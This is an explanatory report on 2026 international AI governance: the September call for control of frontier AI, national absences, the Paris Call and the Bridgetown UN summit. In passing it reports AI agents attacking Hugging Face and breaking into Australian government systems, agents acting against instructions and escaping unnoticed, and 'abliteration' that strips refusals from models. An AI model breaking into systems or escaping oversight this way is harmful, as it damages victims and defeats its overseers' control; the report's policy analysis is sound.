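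The administration had offered an alternative in June, when Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. He argued that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction" and should rely on partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

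But the administration was open to some forms of cooperation. Helberg saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, and American officials were talking to allies about joint responses to certain security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). Just before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported this on the day of the Council meeting. By 8 October the Center on International Cooperation was referring to a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents.

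That arrangement resembles one of the call's requests, the sharing of reports on serious safety incidents, but it would cover only the United States and China. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a notification system between the two governments might help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Kenya or Australia would have no right to hear about the break-in, even if its own network had the same weakness.

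In early August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which led to a voluntary framework under which the government can review frontier models. The government did not publish the rules, as the title of Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, indicates. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. The signatories of the call want mandatory tests and procedures that outsiders can inspect, so the American approach differs on both points, though the tests themselves may be similar.

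However, "voluntary" only partly describes American power over these companies. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. This was probably the Anthropic shutdown that worried Mark Carney. The administration evidently accepts government control of frontier AI but objects to sharing that control with other governments.

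### China prefers the UN and has founded its own organisation

China's absence is harder to reconcile with its position. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes China in its standfirst as "not opposed to international oversight" of AI within a UN framework, and the signatories address their proposal for an institution to UN member states.

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, asked for several similar things at the Council meeting, including better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI risks, and a global framework with broad support as soon as possible. He said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, that developing countries should have a stronger voice, and that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people (Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类*, 2026).

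Fu instead criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology and attempts to make countries choose sides, and said every country had the right to choose its own AI products. He also warned of unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony". He almost certainly meant Washington, with its chip controls and technology alliances. But the list of signatories began with Norway and Finland and consisted mostly of European names, so Beijing could have seen it as another small circle, whatever the intention.

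China also has its own institution to promote. In the same speech, Fu invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which he called the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. Signing a call to "explore creating" another one would have been awkward, and Chinese diplomats could argue that such an organisation already existed.

The testing request may have been another obstacle. China already regulates AI at home, with rules on algorithms and training data and compulsory labels for AI-generated content, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). But it may be less willing to give independent evaluators deep access to Chinese models, especially if some of the evaluators are foreign. Fu also urged countries to support open-source AI. Developers cannot withdraw a model after a bad test once anyone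 can download it, so testing before release is more important for such models, but also a greater burden on the companies that publish them. Fu did not cite testing as a reason for staying out, and no Chinese official is known to have commented on the call.

China's position had not changed by 24 November, when Fu told the Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology and that countries should avoid "inciting bloc confrontation" (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026). If Norway and Finland pursued their institution through the General Assembly, China would have trouble opposing it on principle, but could still argue for years about the institution's powers and where to put it.

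### Britain wants to broker an agreement through the G20

The British government agreed with most of the call. At the Council meeting, Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said the heads of the AI companies were right to warn that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". He promised that Britain would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the presidency.

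This went further than Britain's position a year earlier. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the Council in September 2025 that he also expected very powerful AI to transform politics and daily life, according to the United Nations record of the debate. But he said the only way forward was "resilience", which suggests preparing for the technology more than controlling it.

Burnham's plan is probably the best explanation for his missing signature. Signing one side's text would have made him less useful to the other as a broker, and he needs Trump's agreement more than Støre's. Britain also had less to gain from shared evaluations than most signatories, because its AI Security Institute already tests some American models before release by agreement with the companies. The G20 includes all six absentees, which makes it a better place to seek a bargain than the group of launch signatories.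 But it works by consensus, so any one of the six can block the result.

Britain did not sign the call, but on 12 November its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed a statement of intent in Oslo with Torgeir Micaelsen, the digitalisation minister of Norway, one of the call's initiators. The two governments agreed to explore sharing good practice on AI security, testing and evaluation between Britain's institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, and exchanging knowledge of what advanced systems can do. They also agreed to look for ways "UK and Norwegian initiatives" could strengthen international cooperation, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

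The ministers did not name those initiatives. The call and Burnham's G20 plan are the obvious candidates, but the phrase could cover others. The statement creates no legal obligations, and much of the rest of it is about computing infrastructure, defence and research.

The testing paragraph may be more useful to Norway than another signature. British evaluators have years of experience with frontier models, which few of the signatory countries have, and they can help Norwegian officials judge whether a new model is dangerous.

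### Japan and India were silent about the call

Neither the Japanese nor the Indian government is known to have explained its absence, so any explanation has to come from their other policies.

Japan launched its own effort, the Hiroshima AI Process, when it hosted the G7 in 2023. That process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use, and has no penalties for companies that fail to cooperate. A call for mandatory testing would have gone further than both. Japan also depends on American protection against China and has little reason to embarrass the United States over a non-binding text.

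India has put access and development ahead of control. It hosted the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and its national guidelines of November 2025 advised against a separate AI law for now. But India was open to coalitions that week, since it joined Carney's Partners for Multilateralism on the day of the launch. Indian officials may have found mandatory testing too strict, or may not have had time to clear the text.

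Membership in Pax Silica can't explain much by itself. Both countries belong to it, but so do Australia and Singapore, whose prime ministers signed.

### Bletchley and Paris had the missing names

All six absentees signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and four of them signed the statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

| Country | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | The call, 2026 |
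|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Declined | Not on the list of 25 September |
| China | Signed | Signed | Not on the list of 25 September |
| United Kingdom | Signed as host | Declined | Not on the list of 25 September |
| France | Signed | Signed as host | Signed on 23 September |
| Japan | Signed | Signed | Not on the list of 24 September |
| India | Signed | Signed as co-chair | Not on the list of 24 September |

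The American refusals began after Trump returned to office in January 2025. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government declined to sign the Paris statement for nearly the opposite reason. A spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. British officials could also say the call lacks practical clarity, since its text leaves open who would run the proposed institution and what it could do.

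China's absence is a bigger change. China signed at Bletchley, in a country allied to the United States, and again in Paris. Both times the host had invited Chinese officials and negotiated with them for more than a week. The texts were also easier to accept. At Bletchley, governments recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to cooperate, mainly through existing forums, but did not ask for mandatory testing or a new institution.

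So the call asked for more than earlier efforts did, and fewer of the governments that matter most signed it. But it did gain some signatories that earlier efforts had not. Ten of the 20 launch countries, including Norway and Finland, had not signed at Bletchley.

### Can the call work without the developers' home countries?

A sceptic would say that the signatories are making demands about companies based in other countries. The US government was able to take two models offline worldwide in June, and no signatory has done anything similar. American and Chinese authorities can send inspectors to a developer's offices, demand its records and stop it from training a model, while the German chancellor can only ask the developer to cooperate.

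This objection is very strong against the proposed institution. Verification achieves little if inspectors can't visit the main laboratories. An emergency meeting would also be of limited use if a Chinese model crossed a capability threshold and the Chinese government didn't attend. The objection is weaker against the other requests, because the signatories have some power of their own.

Much of that power comes from the European market. American developers that want to sell to the EU's 450 million people must follow the AI Act, regardless of Trump's views on global governance. But they can also withhold products. In 2024 Meta kept some of its models out of the EU and Apple delayed AI features there, both citing European rules. Market access also gives leverage only over what a company sells, and a developer doesn't need European customers for a model it keeps in its laboratory. Models can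 do harm even during testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The signatories also control parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. The Dutch and German governments both signed. In principle they could make exports conditional on safety rules, and the UAE could do the same for the data centres in Abu Dhabi.

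The signatories are unlikely to try to block the supply of AI chips. ASML's machines contain American technology, so the US government has a say in their export. Nvidia designs its chips in California and has them made in Taiwan, which is not a signatory. If the Dutch government blocked ASML's exports, it would damage one of its most important companies and invite retaliation from a much larger economy. Dutch export controls have so far mostly followed American policy on China. The call does not mention chips or data centres, and the threat to block supply is more useful for getting the signatories a hearing than for forcing anyone to comply.

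A government has clearer authority when an AI system breaks into government computers. The OpenAI agent in the Australian case reached non-public as well as public material in June, according to Reuters. Australia can investigate a break-in on its territory without US permission, and it can demand answers from a company that does business in Australia. Prosecution would be harder, because hacking laws usually require that a person meant to gain access. If an agent acted against its instructions, there may be no such person. Governments that pooled their evidence could at least compare what the companies had told each of them.

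The attack on Hugging Face also shows how much defenders depend on the countries that did not sign. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the Council that the company had used a Chinese model to help fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A signatory country in the same position would probably have to choose between American and Chinese help.

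The developers partly supported the signatories. Sam Altman asked the Council for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for fast incident reporting. Dario Amodei wanted ways for states to verify commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of serious incidents (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). On these points the two American executives were closer to Støre than to Kratsios. They could open their models to Norwegian or Singaporean evaluators now, but a company can easily withdraw a promise when a competitor gets ahead. That is why the signatories want testing to be mandatory.

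Most of the call's signatories have no frontier models to test, so they can't achieve much by setting an example. This weakens the comparison with the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which supporters of starting without the great powers often cite. Canada launched that process, diplomats agreed the text in Oslo in 1997, and more than 120 states signed that December without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty helped make the weapon disreputable, and governments that had stockpiles destroyed tens of millions of mines.

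The landmine treaty also shows that governments may abandon a restriction if a powerful rival does not share it. By January 2026 Finland, Estonia and Latvia had all left the treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. All three countries signed the call eight months later.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Støre likes to cite, is a better precedent. Ireland, another of the call's signatory countries, proposed the idea at the UN in 1958, when it had no nuclear weapons and no influence over those that had them. The General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in 1961. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, after the United States and the Soviet Union had each decided it served their interests and had drafted most of it. China and France joined only in 1992.

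## What have the signatories done since?

There is no sign that the signatories have met as a group since September, named a coordinator or put a draft resolution before the UN. Most of the follow-up came from two meetings in November. In Paris on the 9th, six signatory countries and ten AI companies agreed on a second non-binding text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In Bridgetown, Barbados, on the 23rd, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin talks on a common framework for AI risks.

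The day after the launch, Stubb was among the leaders who pressed for stronger controls in New York, according to the Future of Life Institute's introduction to Aguirre's statement. On 28 October he and Støre issued a joint statement on how to follow up the call, and by 2 November Norway was asking the EU to focus on concrete results in AI.

| Request in September | Follow-up by 5 December 2026 |
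|---|---|
| Companies test models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to evaluate them | In Paris, companies promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate". No signatory government appears to have passed a new law that requires testing |
| Governments coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and spread expertise | In Paris, governments and companies promised a common evaluation framework and better sharing of incident reports. Norway and Britain agreed to explore exchanging testing practice |
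| UN member states explore creating an international institution | Nobody appears to have published a design or a draft resolution. Guterres proposed talks on a framework, which could lead to an institution but need not |

### What governments and companies promised in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. He wrote on X that about fifty people took part, in person or by video. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the participants included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although the United States did not sign.

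The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) is partly a follow-up to the September call. Its signatories name "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" as one of five efforts that helped prepare for it, along with the Security Council meeting of 23 September and the G7's work.

The text is several times as long as the September call and much more technical. Governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. They agree to set up a public repository and publish their evaluation results there in a standard format, except for sensitive findings. They also want incidents classified in the same way everywhere, so that an official in Oslo can correctly interpret a report from a company in Toronto.

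Governments committed to do little on their own. They "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Their firmest promise is to offer secure and confidential channels for company employees and others to report serious risks without fear of retaliation (Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy of the text). A government can set up these channels without anyone else's permission, but most of the people with something to report work in the United States, where a Dutch or Norwegian law would do little to protect them from their employer.

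The developers made these promises:

- They will disclose what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks are known.
- They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- They will build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- They will work on clear internal responsibilities for safety, with adequate resources and independent oversight.

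The shutdown promise goes further than anything in the September call because it also covers models still inside the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents were before they attacked Hugging Face. However, the developers did not say what would make them use a shutdown mechanism, and the mechanism is of little help if nobody notices that the agents have escaped.

They were more careful about open models, which anyone can download and modify. They acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but made no specific promise to prevent it. Mistral and Hugging Face, both signatories, depend on open models for much of their business.

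One sentence, much stricter than the rest, commits all the signatories to ensuring "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. This could matter a good deal in a country with such standards, but Canada has no general AI law, so a developer there would have little to comply with. The signatories also leave open whether a company must follow the standards of its home country or of every country where it sells its models.

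### CeSIA says the Paris Call lacks teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, Stanciuc reported the next day. In September CeSIA had helped write the appeal for governments to negotiate international thresholds and an authority able to verify them, but the Paris signatories agreed to neither. Stanciuc also noted that they set no shared risk limits, so two companies could measure the same danger the same way and still disagree about whether to release a model.

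The text largely supports the criticism. It sets no deadlines or penalties and assigns no one to check whether the signatories keep their word. The promise on independent evaluation is the weakest part. Developers will support such evaluation only "where appropriate" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives outsiders a few days with a finished model could keep this promise without changing anything.

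The Paris Call also looks weak beside an older promise. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Google and Meta made that promise, but Stanciuc found neither among the companies that signed in Paris. The Paris signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork but do not repeat this promise.

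According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), some safety groups nevertheless endorsed the Paris Call, including SaferAI, Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, and AI Safety Connect, which had written the September appeal with CeSIA. They may have reasoned that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the promises in Paris, whereas the companies addressed in the September call had signed nothing. A journalist or a parliamentary committee can now ask either company for its disclosures and shutdown procedures, which puts modest pressure on them that the September call did not.

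### Which governments signed both texts?

The first published list for Paris had six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All six had also signed the September call. By the next morning Government.nl had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The table compares that 10 November list with the September signatories.

| Country or body | The call, September 2026 | Paris Call, list of 10 November |
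|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani | Signed |
| Canada | Mark Carney | Signed |
| Finland | Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo | Signed |
| France | Joined on 23 September | Signed as host |
| Netherlands | Rob Jetten | Signed |
| Norway | Jonas Gahr Støre | Signed |
| Japan | Not on the list of 24 September | Signed |
| Sierra Leone | Not on the launch list | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Not on the list of 25 September | Signed |
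| Australia | Anthony Albanese | Not listed |
| Denmark | Mette Frederiksen | Not listed |
| Estonia | Kristen Michal | Not listed |
| Germany | Friedrich Merz | Not listed |
| Iceland | Kristrún Frostadóttir | Not listed |
| Ireland | Micheál Martin | Not listed |
| Kazakhstan | Kassym-Jomart Tokayev | Not listed |
| Kenya | William Ruto | Not listed |
| Latvia | Edgars Rinkēvičs | Not listed |
| Moldova | Maia Sandu | Not listed |
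| Singapore | Lawrence Wong | Not listed |
| South Africa | Cyril Ramaphosa | Not listed |
| Spain | Pedro Sánchez | Not listed |
| Türkiye | Hakan Fidan | Not listed |
| United Arab Emirates | Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan | Not listed |
| Austria, Luxembourg and Romania | Joined by 24 September | Not listed |
| European Commission | Ursula von der Leyen | Not listed |

The Paris lists give only country names under the heading "Heads of States and Governments", so it isn't clear whether Stubb or Orpo signed for Finland. If the heading is accurate, someone senior to the foreign minister signed for Bahrain this time. Bahrain's signature is also slight evidence that it never withdrew from the September call, since it would have had little reason to praise the call in November if it had.

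Only five of the 20 launch countries were on the Paris list of 10 November. Germany's absence is surprising because the German company Black Forest Labs signed. The Commission's is more surprising because it supervises the most capable models in the EU. But the Canadian government described the list as open and still changing, and on 23 November Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). If each head of state or government represented a different country, nine more countries had joined in two weeks. Macron gave no names, so some or all of the nine could be September signatories.

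Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, was on the Canadian list of companies but not on the Dutch one, which had nine. It may have withdrawn, or someone may have dropped its name while adding Japan's.

Britain and Japan were the most important additions, because both had stayed out in September. The Paris text does not describe testing as mandatory or propose an institution, the two features that probably made the September text difficult for them. They also had more time, since France prepared a meeting while Støre and Stubb had only a week of phone calls. After the meeting, Britain still wanted to pursue its own plan to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

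### The Paris Call does not advance the institution

In September the signatories wanted UN members to "explore creating an international institution". In Paris they saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The Paris wording is much weaker. The Paris signatories have yet to decide whether they need a mechanism, which could be as simple as a shared mailbox and would deal only with incident reports. They do not mention capability thresholds or emergency meetings of states.

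Not all versions of the text include the word "verification". In the French and Dutch versions, the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The version from the Prime Minister of Canada omits verification from that list, probably because someone was still editing the sentence on the day. The word appears nowhere else in the Dutch version, so the signatories do not explain who would verify what.

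Norway and Finland signed the Paris Call seven weeks after launching the September call, but they had not necessarily changed their minds about a UN body. A meeting with company executives is an unusual place to found one, and Britain and Japan might not have signed if Norway and Finland had insisted on it. The Paris Call did more for the September requests on testing and incident reports, which companies and a few willing governments can act on by themselves.

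### Guterres asked for a framework within a year

The Bridgetown summit came closer to the third request. The UN and Barbados co-hosted it, and more than 250 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, Xinhua reported in Chinese. Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, with support for countries that could not manage these alone.

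Guterres wanted states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. Much of this matches the September call, and his "independent oversight" is arguably stronger than the call's "enable verification". But he did not propose a new institution or emergency meetings when AI systems reach capability thresholds. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to start.

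Finland's minister of transport and communications, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded Stubb and Støre's call (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). Ranne had an obvious interest in claiming some of the credit for Finland, but Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, gave her claim some support. Mottley said people at the summit wanted governments to back an international initiative to keep humans in control of frontier AI. She does not name the initiative in Xinhua's account, but her description fits the September call well.

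The summit's own call to action mainly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. The September signatories had asked for access to expertise and evaluation but not to chips, so the proposal went further towards what African governments had wanted.

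Shared evaluation also has to work in the places where the models are used. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported the day before the summit that models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles (allAfrica). A model that passes its tests in English could still give dangerous medical advice in Swahili. Kenya, a September signatory, would learn little about that risk from a published American test report.

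### Too little for the Future of Life Institute, too much for Washington

Anthony Aguirre called the wave of appeals from leaders in September "inspiring", but he thought the AI companies had already lost control of their products and could not regulate themselves. His institute's introduction repeated the common mistake of attributing the call to "22 countries". Of the measures he had demanded, the Paris signatories addressed only liability in November, and they did no more than recognise a need for it. There is no sign that Støre or Stubb replied to Aguirre directly.

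In his message to Bridgetown, Macron moved towards another of Aguirre's demands, that countries bar unsafe companies from their markets. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they get access to markets. That would turn a voluntary text into something close to a licence, and it would apply even to companies that had not signed. The Paris text contains no such condition, and Macron cannot impose one alone because France shares its market rules with the rest of the EU.

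Mottley wanted something similar for small states. An interviewer asked her whether an AI company should pay for the damage if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and whether her government needed a "kill switch" to block the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both and added that the switch had to be a condition of any sale (allAfrica). Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could easily refuse to sell there. Her idea would have a better chance if the September signatories made the same demand together.

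Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation published a mostly descriptive account on 8 October. He wrote that AI governance was advancing through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and new UN processes open to all countries. He thought these efforts might eventually come together at the UN. The Paris and Bridgetown meetings both fit his description. A coalition can agree on a text in weeks because it leaves out governments that object, but the September signatories want a UN institution, which will eventually require the support of some of the governments they left out.

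No prominent critic appears to have attacked the September call by name for going too far. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, came closest when he warned the Security Council about global governance. The events of the autumn give his worry little support, although international bodies do sometimes gain powers over time. The signatories weakened their wording on an institution between September and November, and the text from the Paris discussion, which Bessent joined, included no global authority.
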